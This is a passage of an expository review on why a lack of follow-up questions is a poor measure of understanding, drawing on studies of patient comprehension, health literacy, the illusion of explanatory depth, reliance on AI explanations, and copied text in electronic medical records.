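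In research on medical visits, embarrassment and the wish to be a good patient come up repeatedly as reasons for not asking questions. *Question prompt lists and endorsement of question‐asking support patients*, a study of lists of suggested questions for patients, reports that several participants hesitated to ask anything unless the doctor made them comfortable. It also describes earlier work by Frosch and colleagues, in which patients avoided questions because they didn't want to appear "difficult". Those patients knew they were missing information and did extra work outside the consultation to find it, but their doctors could easily have thought they were satisfied.

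People who find health information hardest to follow may be the least willing to admit it. *Assessing Health Literacy Among Hospitalized Patients*, a Polish study, notes that embarrassment often leads people with limited health literacy to avoid doctors or hide their difficulty, even from relatives. Someone who hides it from family is unlikely to reveal it in a message to a clinic.

Money and access also affect how many follow-up questions patients send. Guo and colleagues report that message volume fell modestly after CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, decided in 2020 to let clinicians bill for some messages. Billing didn't make clinicians' answers clearer, but a clinic that judged its answers by the number of follow-up questions would have recorded an improvement. They also report that people with limited English or low health literacy use portal messaging less, and many of them may not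 send even a first question.

Some of these pressures are probably weaker with a chatbot, because users can question it in private and don't have to worry about its workload. That would make readers more likely to ask when they know they are confused, but it wouldn't help those who haven't noticed a gap in their understanding. A fluent explanation or a list of sources may make such gaps harder to notice.

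### Gaps that patients do not notice

How much silence reveals therefore depends largely on how often people notice that they have misunderstood. Engel, Heisler and colleagues (2009), in *Patient Comprehension of Emergency Department Care and Instructions*, measured this directly. They interviewed 140 English-speaking adults, or their main caregivers, after the patients had left emergency departments in two health systems. The interviews covered four areas:

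- the diagnosis and its cause
- the care the patient had received
- what to do after leaving
- when to return

Participants rated how well they understood each area and then described what they remembered. Two researchers independently compared each description with the patient's chart and scored the match on a five-step scale from none to complete. Any score below complete counted as a deficit.

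By that standard, 78% of patients had a deficit in at least one area and 51% in two or more. Of the deficits, 34% concerned what to do after leaving and 15% concerned the diagnosis and its cause. When their comprehension was deficient, patients perceived difficulty only 20% of the time.

The 78% figure is high partly because the standard was strict. Patients counted as deficient even if their account nearly matched the chart, or if they had understood an instruction in the department but forgotten it by the interview. Engel and other colleagues looked for severe gaps in a later study, summarized in The Hospitalist. They found them in 40.1% of patients for home care and 50.7% for instructions on when to return, but in only 3.2% each for diagnosis and medication. The sample excluded people with cognitive impairment, psychiatric disease or several diagnoses, who might have done worse.

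More recent results are no better. Hagerman, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, questioned 90 patients as they left an urban emergency department. The median patient completely understood 40% of the topics that applied to them. For newly prescribed medicines, 60% fully understood the purpose but only 30% the name, a gap that could lead a patient to take two tablets for the same condition. Only 18% fully understood when to come back. This is a conference abstract based on one person's scoring. Only 74% of the patients reported getting instructions from their physician, so some of the gaps may concern things nobody explained rather than explanations the patients misunderstood.

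### What silence would show among 100 patients

The figures from Engel and colleagues allow a rough calculation. It is only an illustration, because it applies results from spoken care in an emergency department to a written exchange and assumes that everyone who notices a difficulty asks about it.

Take 100 patients, 78 of whom have misunderstood something. Suppose a fifth of those 78, about 16 patients, notice and ask, and nobody else does. Of the 84 who stay silent, 62 (74%) have misunderstood something. So when a patient asks nothing, the clinic should lower its estimate of the chance that they have misunderstood something from 78% to only 74%.

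The same result follows from the symbols used earlier, where *m* is the share of readers who misunderstand, *p* the chance that one of them asks, and *q* the chance that a reader who understands asks anyway. The odds of misunderstanding are the number of people who misunderstand for each one who understands. Among silent readers,

odds of misunderstanding = *m* / (1 − *m*) × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)

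The first fraction is the odds among all readers, here about 3.5 to 1. The second is the factor by which silence changes those odds, so a value of 1 would mean that silence carries no information. When *p* is 20% and *q* is zero, the second fraction equals 0.8, which lowers the odds to about 2.8 to 1.

Changing the assumptions changes the result, in some cases a great deal. All the numbers in this table are per 100 patients.

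| Assumptions | Ask | Stay silent | Silent and mistaken | Share of the silent who are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 misunderstand, 20% of them ask, nobody else does | 16 | 84 | 62 | 74% |
| 78 misunderstand, 10% of them ask, nobody else does | 8 | 92 | 70 | 76% |
| 78 misunderstand, 20% of them ask, and so do 30% of those who understand | 22 | 78 | 62 | 80% |
| 78 misunderstand, 90% of them ask, nobody else does | 70 | 30 | 8 | 26% |
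| 20 misunderstand, 20% of them ask, nobody else does | 4 | 96 | 16 | 17% |

Silence is strong evidence of understanding only in the fourth row, where nine in ten confused patients ask. If only 20 patients in 100 misunderstood, most silent patients would have understood, but the clinic could not have learned this from their silence, which lowers the estimated chance of misunderstanding only from 20% to 17%. Most silent readers of very clear messages understand them because the messages are clear. If patients who understand ask more often than those who don't, a silent patient is slightly more likely than average to have misunderstood.

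The calculation treats the 20% as a share of patients, which may be wrong. *Majority of emergency patients don't understand discharge instructions*, a trade report on the study, also presents the figure that way. But the abstract's wording, "only 20% of the time when they demonstrated deficient comprehension", better fits a share of the areas in which patients had deficits. A patient with deficits in two areas would then count twice, and might notice one deficit but not the other.

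On that reading, more than a fifth of the patients with deficits could have noticed at least one. Of every 100 patients, 27 had a deficit in one area and 51 had deficits in two, three or four. If patients have a 20% chance of noticing each deficit, independently of the others, then between 24 and 36 of the 78 would notice something, depending on how many deficits the 51 had. If everyone who noticed something asked about it, between 66% and 71% of the silent patients would still have misunderstood. This makes silence a slightly better sign of understanding than the 74% figure did, but the overall picture changes little. Counting deficits rather than patients also shows that a patient who asks about one deficit and gets a good answer may still go home mistaken about another.

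### Who asks questions

Patients who understand more may also ask more questions, and research on health literacy offers some support for this. For *Patients With Limited Health Literacy Ask Fewer Questions During Office Visits* (2017), Menendez, van Hoorn and colleagues recorded 84 first visits to three hand surgeons and then tested the patients' health literacy. Patients with limited literacy asked five questions on average, including one about their treatment, while the others asked nine, including three about treatment. Nonwhite patients also asked fewer questions than white patients, five compared with nine.

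The review *Addressing health literacy in patient decision aids* describes a similar pattern in an earlier primary care study. Researchers audiotaped 57 visits and found that patients who read at or below a sixth-grade level asked a median of four questions about their medical care, compared with six for better readers. The difference in total questions, seven versus ten, could have been due to chance. Patients with low literacy were more likely to ask the doctor to repeat something and less likely to refer to medicines by name. Someone who knows her tablets only by their color has a harder time asking about them, particularly in writing.

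Neither study tested what the patients had understood by the end of the visit. But in the emergency department that Hagerman and colleagues studied, patients with low literacy had nearly three times the odds of scoring in the bottom quarter for understanding. (With only 90 patients, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 8.) If the patients who understand least also ask the fewest questions, a system rewarded for getting fewer follow-up questions would look most successful with those patients.

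Other studies found no such difference, at least when somebody invited questions. In *Health literacy–listening skill and patient questions following cancer prevention and screening discussions*, Mazor, Rubin and colleagues (2015) had 433 adults listen to three acted consultations about cancer prevention and screening. After each one, an interviewer told them to imagine that the doctor was in the room and asked, "What questions would you have for him?" The researchers sorted the questions into six kinds, such as risks and benefits or details of the procedure. People who had scored below the median on a test of understanding spoken health information asked 3.06 of the six kinds on average, and those who had scored above it asked 3.17, a difference that chance could easily explain. Comparing the bottom quarter with everyone else gave the same result.

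The two groups did differ in what they wanted to know. Higher scorers asked a somewhat wider range of questions about risks and benefits, such as how often a stool test misses a cancer. Lower scorers asked a wider range about their own situation, such as whether a clear stool test would spare them a colonoscopy. A general answer is unlikely to settle questions about a person's own situation, such as "Do I stop the white ones?"

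Mazor and colleagues counted the kinds of question people asked, not the number of questions, so their result doesn't directly contradict the studies of real visits. Their participants were also fairly well educated (about three-quarters had attended college). They weren't taking up a busy doctor's time, and the interviewer had explicitly encouraged them to ask questions. The findings are consistent if people with low literacy have as many questions as anyone else but ask fewer of them without prompting.

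The hand surgeons asked whether patients had any questions in only 24 of the 84 visits, and 19 of those 24 patients then asked something. This doesn't show that the invitation prompted their questions, because Menendez and colleagues did not compare these patients with similar ones who got no invitation. Patients asked several questions per visit on average, so many of the 19 might have asked something anyway.

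*Patient-Clinician Decision Making for Stable Angina* (Savitz, Dobler and colleagues, 2019) also found little sign that literacy affects how many of the most important questions patients ask. The study analyzed 53 recorded Mayo Clinic visits in which patients and clinicians discussed treatment for stable angina, a recurring chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries. Patients in both literacy groups asked an average of 0.9 questions per visit about risks, side effects or relief of symptoms. Those with low literacy asked more questions about logistics and other matters, an average of 4.2 per visit compared with 2.6. However, only ten of the patients had low literacy, as judged by a single question about their confidence in filling out medical forms.

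Patients at all literacy levels asked few clinical questions in these visits, and 27 of the 53 asked none. Prior knowledge probably doesn't explain their silence. In the larger group of 118 patients from the same trial, the team's regression implies that those who received usual care answered only about 40% of the knowledge questions correctly after the visit. Patients whose clinicians used a conversation aid, a tool that helps clinician and patient compare treatments together, scored about 23 percentage points higher.

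Inviting a patient to ask questions can bring out only the ones she knows she has. To find gaps she hasn't noticed, a clinician has to check her understanding, for example through teach-back, in which the patient explains the instructions in her own words.

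## Answers that seem complete to the reader

A reader won't ask about a gap she hasn't noticed, and some answers make gaps harder to notice. Apparent completeness is the reader's sense that she has nothing more to ask. The patient with the blood pressure tablets had this sense because every heading in the reply had something under it and none of it puzzled her.

Wrong answers often seem complete when they come with tidy reasons. An answer can also seem complete when it leaves out something the reader needs, because nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing. Even when a clinic's reply is accurate and covers what matters, a patient can find it complete and still fail a test on which tablets to take. Whether an answer seems complete is more closely related to whether readers feel they understand it, but the two can differ. Someone can understand every word of "take with food" and still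 want to know how much food.

In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, physics education researchers Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) use "illusion of understanding" to mean a learner's mistaken belief that an explanation is correct and well made, that she has understood it, and that she needs no further instruction. A learner who believes she needs no further instruction has no reason to ask questions, and they warn that she may stop learning too early.

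### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they could explain the way things work. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then did four things:

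1. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers.
2. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
3. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.
4. They rated their understanding again.

The ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), stories (movie plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta).

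That comparison limits how much of the blood pressure case the illusion can explain. "Stop the white tablets and take the new one" is a procedure, so the patient would probably overrate her knowledge of how the medicine works more than her knowledge of what to take. But the emergency patients Engel and colleagues interviewed noticed only a fifth of the gaps in their understanding. Many of those gaps concerned what to do at home, so people can evidently overlook gaps in their knowledge of procedures too.

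Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four causes that psychologists have proposed for the illusion. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They mistake being able to name the parts of a system for knowing how it works. Complex topics have no obvious point at which an explanation is finished. Few people get much practice at explaining. The second and third causes seem the most relevant to written answers. Headings give readers names for the parts, and if the topic has no natural end, readers may assume the explanation is complete when the text stops.

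Only some requests to explain expose the illusion of understanding. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), people who explained in detail how a policy would work lowered their estimate of how well they understood it, and their views became more moderate. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing the policy had neither effect. By analogy, a patient might easily say why she takes a medicine but discover a gap in her understanding only when she has to describe how she will take it tomorrow morning.

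When people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, the drop doesn't show exactly what they failed to understand. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence. In the standard procedure, people rate themselves both times, so the change in ratings can't replace scoring the explanation itself.

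Reading about something can raise people's ratings of how well they understand it. In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) asked 170 students to rate how well they understood the workings of ChatGPT. Eighty of them then tried to explain how it works, and their ratings fell. The other 90 read a university message warning them against using ChatGPT's text in assignments, and their ratings rose. The message covered fraud, unreliable sources and the chance of being caught, so it probably taught them little about how ChatGPT works.

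Getting an explanation from a chatbot may strengthen the illusion further. *Overconfidence without Understanding* compared three groups of university students, 102 in total. One group put four questions to a customized ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had fixed in advance. The second group received the same texts directly, and the third received nothing. All the students then predicted how well they could explain the answers, wrote their explanations and rated them. The chatbot group showed the largest difference between prediction and later self-rating. It also wrote less accurate explanations than the group that received the texts directly.

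Both groups had the same material, so how they obtained it seems to have mattered. The students who asked for the explanation may have felt they had dealt with the question and read the reply less closely. The experiment was small, and the researchers judged the explanations partly by length and variety of vocabulary, which are indirect signs of accuracy. But it is one of the few experiments to compare how well chatbot users expected to explain something with what they then wrote.

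### Explanations, sources and follow-up questions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) came close to directly measuring how complete an answer seems to the reader. In the study, 308 people each answered eight factual questions, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictitious AI system whose replies the team had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Participants gave their own final answer, and could also write a follow-up question for Theta or tick a box to say they were satisfied and would not ask one.

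The experiment varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once.

| Added to the answer | Asked a follow-up, right answer | Asked a follow-up, wrong answer | Accepted the right answer | Accepted the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.4% | 65.3% | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 28.2% | 27.6% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
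| Sources | 34.4% | 47.1% | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 12.7% | 25.6% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When the answer was wrong, adding an explanation cut follow-up questions by 38 percentage points and raised acceptance of the answer by about 5. Adding sources cut questions by 18 points and lowered acceptance by 10. The result for explanations supports the third premise of the argument against counting questions, that some features of answers suppress questions without improving understanding. However, the experiment measured whether people ended up with the right answer, not what they understood.

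Participants found the explanations about equally good whether the answer was right or wrong. When an explanation came without sources, they rated its justification at 5.52 on a seven-point scale for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

Their silence was just as uninformative. The earlier formula for silent readers multiplies the odds of misunderstanding by (1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*). Here *p* is the chance that a reader asks a follow-up question after a wrong answer, and *q* is the chance after a right answer. With an explanation alone, the factor is 0.724 / 0.718, or about 1.01, so a reader's silence gives essentially no information about whether Theta was right. With sources alone, it is 0.529 / 0.656, or about 0.81, so silence is a weak sign of a right answer.

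Sources helped partly because some people opened them. When Theta was wrong, 37.0% of those who clicked on a source reached the right answer, compared with 24.2% of those who had sources but did not click. The people who clicked may also have been more careful. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When answers were right and had no explanation, sources reduced follow-up questions by 37 percentage points, although only 28% of participants clicked. This means at least 9 in 100 no longer wanted to ask a follow-up question because of links they had not opened.

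Some of the wrong explanations contained a visible contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave figures of about 213 million people for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Such contradictions made participants more cautious, but they still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that had them, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations.

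Whether fewer questions went with worse results overall depends on how often the system is right. Theta was right half the time. At that rate, people who saw sources alone finished with the right answer in 52.6% of cases, compared with 51.5% for both additions and 47.7% for an explanation alone. If people reacted in the same way to a system that was right nine times out of ten, the order would change:

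| Added to the answer | Final answer right, system right 50% of the time | Final answer right, system right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 51.5% | 74.2% |

The second column of results is a projection, not a measurement by Kim and colleagues. It suggests that with a reliable system, the format that prompts the fewest follow-up questions can also leave the most readers with the right answer. In that case, an operator who picked the format with the fewest questions would choose well, but would not learn which readers had received wrong answers.

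Kim and colleagues also used unusual questions, keeping only those that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. The wrong answer to these questions tended to sound more plausible than the right one. When an answer was given on its own, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

Follow-up questions would not necessarily have helped either. In a preliminary study by the same team, 16 people answered questions using the mid-2024 version of ChatGPT. They then repeated the tasks with encouragement to ask for sources, request a different explanation or challenge the answer. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so for some of them the extra exchange mainly made the matter seem more settled.

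### After a clarifying question

Asking users more clarifying questions also affects how they treat the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people each use an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half received a plan straight away. The other half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences, then received a plan based on their answers.

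Each plan had three parts, and each part had to meet one requirement, which stayed on the screen. Two of the three plans each person saw broke a requirement. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be working within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it herself, respect her choice, and then recommend a lock that takes two weeks to arrive.

| Measure | No clarifying questions | Two clarifying questions |
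|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Erroneous plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Plans followed by a written request | 54% | 40% |
| Erroneous plans where the request named the error | 38% | 30% |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

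People who had answered questions spent about a third less time reviewing the plans. This was true even when the plan was correct, so the difference was not just time the other group spent dealing with errors. The two groups did not differ significantly in their general trust in the assistant. Those who had answered questions seem to have decided that these particular plans needed less checking.

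People were more likely to accept a plan unchanged when its error was in a part that a clarifying question had addressed. They accepted 60% of these plans, compared with 43% when the error was in a part that no question had addressed, which was close to the 39% in the group that answered no questions. They also named the error less often when it was near the topic of a question, in 23% of cases compared with 37%.

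The evidence that clarifying questions made people miss more errors overall is weaker. Users named the error 30% of the time with clarifying questions and 38% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Users also accepted more plans partly because the plans fit their preferences better. Without clarifying questions, the assistant picked those preferences at random, so a user might ask for a change because she wanted someone else to install the lock, without noticing that the lock would arrive late. With clarifying questions, requests based on preferences fell by about 7 percentage points on the erroneous plans, close to the 8-point fall in requests that named the error.

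Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining effect. Users may feel that part of a plan is settled once they have discussed it with the AI, or they may look only briefly at a paragraph that visibly follows their own choice because it seems well considered. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because asking the user and tailoring the text always occurred together. People may also have reviewed the text more quickly because they had already thought about the options.

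The first explanation fits Clark and Brennan's account of grounding. When the assistant asks a question and uses the reply, it gives the user evidence that it has understood her request. The plan that follows is a new contribution, and she has not yet shown that she understands it. If her sense of mutual understanding carries over from the request to the plan, she will treat both as grounded when only the request is. The same could happen at the clinic if the system asked the patient whether she would rather take her tablet in the morning or the evening, and then wrote "every evening, as you prefer". She might feel that her tablets had been discussed and think even less about the white ones.

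The participants did not have to live in the apartment or install the lock, and people may check more carefully when they face the consequences themselves. The errors were also ones that people could find by comparing the plan with a list on the same screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six found an error like this, but only one found a factual error that they could check against the sources.

### Three reasons for asking less

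Readers may ask fewer follow-up questions because the answer is better, because it is more convincing, or because they feel understood. A count of these questions combines all three effects. In the experiment with Theta, explanations made right answers more useful and wrong answers more convincing, and reduced questions by a similar amount in both cases. In the planning experiment, asking clarifying questions led to plans that suited people better, and it also made people feel understood.

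A satisfying answer can also lead readers to ask more questions. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which a satisfying explanation made people more curious about related topics. For example, a patient who understands what her medicine does might then ask whether she can eat grapefruit while taking it.

Both experiments measured reliance and checking, not comprehension. Kim and colleagues recorded which answer people chose and whether they opened the sources. Zheng and colleagues recorded how long people looked at a plan and whether they accepted or corrected it. A person could choose the right answer about Brazil without being able to say why it was right, or understand a plan in full but never compare it with the requirements.

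### When researchers test the feeling

Studies of explainable AI, which tries to show people how a predictive model reaches its outputs, have measured perceived understanding more often. For *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of the factors behind a model's predictions, with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings rose most among participants with the least experience of such charts.

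Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the models better. Their analysis links nearly all of the gain in trust to the gain in perceived understanding, and whether that is good news depends on whether the understanding was real. The explanations could also have raised trust without helping anyone understand the models, because the team had told GPT-5.6 Sol to end each one with the practical benefits. One ended with the statement that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

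Chromik and colleagues had earlier tested whether this feeling of understanding holds up. They showed people 16 loan applications, each with a model's predicted risk of default and shading to mark which details had influenced the prediction. Participants then had to explain and apply what they had learned about the model. In both a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, participants thought they understood the model less well after being tested.

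Readers may also fill gaps in an explanation without realizing it. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people who used explanations of an AI system's decisions on credit card limits. Participants generally read the explanations correctly when these contained the information they were looking for. When it was missing, they often invented a plausible answer and took it to be part of the explanation. For example, one curve showed how the score would change with a single factor, and some participants treated its shape as evidence of that factor's importance.

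Giving these participants more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. So Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that first tells users what the current explanation cannot show and why their conclusion doesn't follow, then supplies the missing information. They tested 316 people online on what the explanations conveyed and which conclusions they did not support. The new chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognize unsupported conclusions, and knowing what an explanation leaves out gives readers a reason to ask about it.

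Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer measured both belief and knowledge, though they used physics videos, not AI. In an experiment with 244 students, those who applied the video's content to a new situation after watching had a smaller illusion of understanding than those who only watched, by 0.69 standard deviations. A second experiment with 175 students found that simple recall tasks worked about as well in the long term. Students who knew less about the subject beforehand were more prone to the illusion, which would be worrying if the same is true of patients.

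However, people sometimes judge their own understanding accurately. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compares people who programmed with a coding agent, which writes and edits code, with people who used a chatbot. The agent users completed the task more accurately but did worse on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. Their ratings of their own understanding matched their scores on those questions. Unlike the readers in the other studies, they received a finished product more than an explanation, which may have made it easier to see how little they knew about it.

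The number of questions a reader asks may be a poor guide to how well she understands, even when the system encourages her to ask. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people read fixed research summaries written by a person and AI-generated ones that they could discuss with the system. The number of messages they sent did not predict how much better they understood the interactive version than the fixed one. The correlation was 0.14, and with so few participants the true value could be anything from slightly negative to moderately positive.

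## Copied text in medical records

Clinicians were filling medical records with long, complete-looking text well before AI systems drafted replies to patients. Much of it comes from copy-forward, which means reusing text from an earlier note in a new one. Suppose the patient with high blood pressure is in hospital, and on Monday a junior doctor writes, "Start new blood pressure tablet tomorrow." On Tuesday the doctor copies Monday's note, adds the latest results and overlooks that sentence. The new note looks complete, but a nurse who reads it on Tuesday night will think the tablet starts on Wednesday.

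### Why clinicians copy

Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students at Oregon Health & Science University for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*. One called copying "a survival mechanism", and another a "necessary evil". Interviewees said it saved time when they had many patients, kept colleagues informed and preserved the exact wording of radiology reports, but all of them said it could also introduce errors. The interviewees were volunteers, and the university had been discussing whether to restrict or ban copying, which may have affected their answers.

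Clinicians write each note for several kinds of reader. The next clinician needs to know what has changed and what to do. Billing staff need evidence of the work they charge for, and a lawyer may later look for proof that the doctor considered a particular risk. Some interviewees compared the note to a Wikipedia page about the patient because it serves so many purposes. A clinician who leaves something out risks a refused payment or a lawsuit, while an unnecessary paragraph mostly wastes other people's time, so it is safer to include whatever anyone might ask for.

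A note can be a complete record, containing everything someone might later look for, and still be unusable if the reader can't find what she needs in time or can't tell whether it is still true. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021) found that doctors at two Seattle hospitals signed 29% of their daily notes after 4 p.m., and that colleagues opened these notes less often than those signed before noon.

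A long note can still be usable. In the Seattle team's focus groups, nurses preferred detailed notes and wanted more about discharge plans, but they would have removed the laboratory and radiology sections. Service leaders wanted to keep the medication list.

### How much text repeats

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) reports the largest count of copied text. It covers 104 million notes about almost 2 million adult patients, written from 2015 to 2020 at Penn Medicine, a health system based in Philadelphia. Of the 33 billion words in these notes, 50.1% duplicated earlier text about the same patient. Slightly more than half of the duplicated text came from the writer's own earlier notes, and the rest came from other people's notes.

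To find duplicates, a program moved a ten-word window along each note, one word at a time. It marked all ten words as duplicates if they had appeared in the same order in an earlier note about that patient or earlier in the same note. For example, a copied 12-word sentence with new text on either side contains three windows, which all match, so all 12 words count as duplicates. But if the doctor changes the sixth word, all three windows contain the change, so none match and no words in the sentence count as duplicates.

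The method misses paraphrases and lightly edited copies, so the true share of repeated information is probably higher. It also counts standard phrases that a template inserts into every note, although nobody copied them from an older note.

The share of duplicated text rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% for notes written in 2020. Part of that rise may be because the collection begins in January 2015, so notes from that year could be compared with few earlier notes.

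*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) largely avoided this problem by comparing each note only with the same author's previous note about the patient. In outpatient notes at the Oregon university, the median share of repeated text rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. Repetition seems to have grown, but perhaps more slowly than the Penn figures suggest. The median note also grew by 60%, from 401 words to 642.

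Much of the repetition in these outpatient notes probably came from templates. In 2018, templates supplied 55.9% of the text on average, typing 29.4% and copying 14.7%. Longer notes were not always more repetitive. After adjustment for other factors, notes by doctors in training were 26% longer than other clinicians' notes but repeated less of the previous note.

### Errors in copied text

*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 60,127 notes written in one intensive care unit at an Oregon university from 2017 to 2022. The hospital's software records where each character in a note came from, so the researchers didn't have to infer copying from matching words. In notes by residents, who are doctors in specialist training, the copied share rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. The copied share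 did not rise in notes by supervising doctors.

A reviewer then compared the copied text in 173 resident notes from 2022 with orders, test results and medication records. The copied text contained at least one error in 149 of the notes (86%), with 521 errors in total.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 | The plan left out an antibiotic that the patient had been prescribed |
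| Commission | 143 | The note mentioned no new imaging, although staff had taken two scans in the past day |
| Temporal | 58 | The note described stopping a heart drug that staff had since restarted |

These results don't show that copying causes more errors than typing. The reviewer masked the typed and templated text, so there is no error rate for typed text to compare. Most of the errors were omissions, which doctors can also make when they type. Longer notes did not contain more errors in total, and only temporal errors became more common as the share of copied text rose, with a weak correlation of 0.22. There was only one reviewer, so nobody checked how consistent the judgments were. Grattan and colleagues did not examine whether any errors affected patients.

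Payne and colleagues assessed risk in a smaller sample. The median daily note in Seattle was 66% similar to the previous day's. One physician examined the text carried over in 88 pairs of consecutive notes and found some risk from human copying in 23. Another found some risk in 5 of 29 pairs. Most of the risks were minimal and none were major. In one case, the plan still included "will obtain MRI" although the results of that scan appeared elsewhere in the note.

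The Oregon figure of 86% and the Seattle figure of roughly one in five are compatible because the Oregon reviewer counted any mismatch with the patient's other records, while the Seattle physicians looked for copied text that could mislead someone.

### Duplication and scatter

Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a rational response to record systems that require a new document for every visit and every author. Some facts, such as an allergy or the reason a treatment failed, matter for years. Copying them into the latest note means colleagues who have no time to read the older notes can still see them. If a hospital banned copying and changed nothing else, doctors might write down only what was new, and readers would have to search many notes for the rest.

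To measure this problem, which they call scatter, the team calculated how many notes a clinician would have to open to find 500 words of new text:

scatter = 500 / average number of new words per note

Notes about telephone calls contained 42 new words on average, so a clinician would need to open about 12 of them. The history and examination that doctors write when they admit a patient contained 798, so part of one would provide the same amount of new text. Many types of note had either high duplication or high scatter. Telephone notes repeated little but scattered information widely, while daily progress notes did the reverse. Notes about operations had low duplication and low scatter, since each describes a single event and needs no daily update.

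The formula includes the number of notes a clinician opens but not the number of words she reads. If half of each note repeats old text, she has to read 1,000 words to find 500 new ones. Copying therefore gives her less to search but more to read, and she also has to work out which copied statements are still true.

This comparison of different types of note doesn't show what would happen if a hospital banned copying. Grattan and colleagues cite research in which restrictions on copying reduced readmissions, but add that bans have not proved a lasting way to curb the practice. Steinkamp and colleagues would prefer a shared document that clinicians edit in place, with older versions stored for legal purposes. A fact that doesn't change would then need to appear only once. Some clinicians interviewed by Corby and colleagues suggested a smaller change, having the software mark copied text and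 name its original author.

### What readers take from long notes

The obvious experiment would be to give clinicians either a concise or a repetitive version of the same record and then test what they understood, but such experiments are hard to find. *Impact of a Prototype Visualization Tool for New Information* (Farri, Rahman and colleagues, 2012) is one of the closest. Eight newly qualified doctors thought aloud while working through patients' records. Each used one record in which software highlighted new information and another without highlighting. On average, they mentioned 2.3 pieces of information that they couldn't find when using the highlighted record, and 6.8 when using the other.

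With only eight participants, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The notes were also equally repetitive with and without highlighting, so the experiment tested highlighting as a remedy for repetition and did not measure the harm repetition does.

Experienced doctors may cope with long notes by skipping most of the text. Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014), in *What do physicians read (and ignore) in electronic progress notes?*, tracked the eye movements of ten hospital doctors as they read three notes. The doctors spent the most time on the section containing the note writer's impression and plan, which they read slowly. They passed quickly over medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results. When they briefed an imaginary colleague afterward, only 9% of what they said came from outside the impression and plan.

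Skipping the imported data saves time but doesn't protect readers from errors in the plan. In the Oregon intensive care notes, 450 of the 521 errors in copied text were in the assessment and plan, which corresponds to the section these doctors read most closely.

Close reading also takes time. *Call me Dr Ishmael*, a study of the growing number of notes available to emergency doctors, points out that a doctor who sees three new patients an hour has about 20 minutes per patient for the record, examination, treatment and discharge instructions. In an experiment in *Reading and skimming clinical information*, medical students who were skimming did not slow down for incorrect clinical statements, a sign that they were not comparing the text with what they knew. Students are less experienced than the doctors who read hospital notes, and the statements were not copied text from a real record.

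*Investigation of Information Overload in Electronic Health Records*, a plan for an eye-tracking study, states that researchers do not yet understand how overload arises or how it affects patient safety. Long, repetitive notes could plausibly impair clinicians' comprehension, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

### AI note-writing tools

Hospitals now use AI systems called ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the clinician to edit. These could make copying less tempting because they reduce typing, but Corby and colleagues knew of no study that had measured their effect on copied text.

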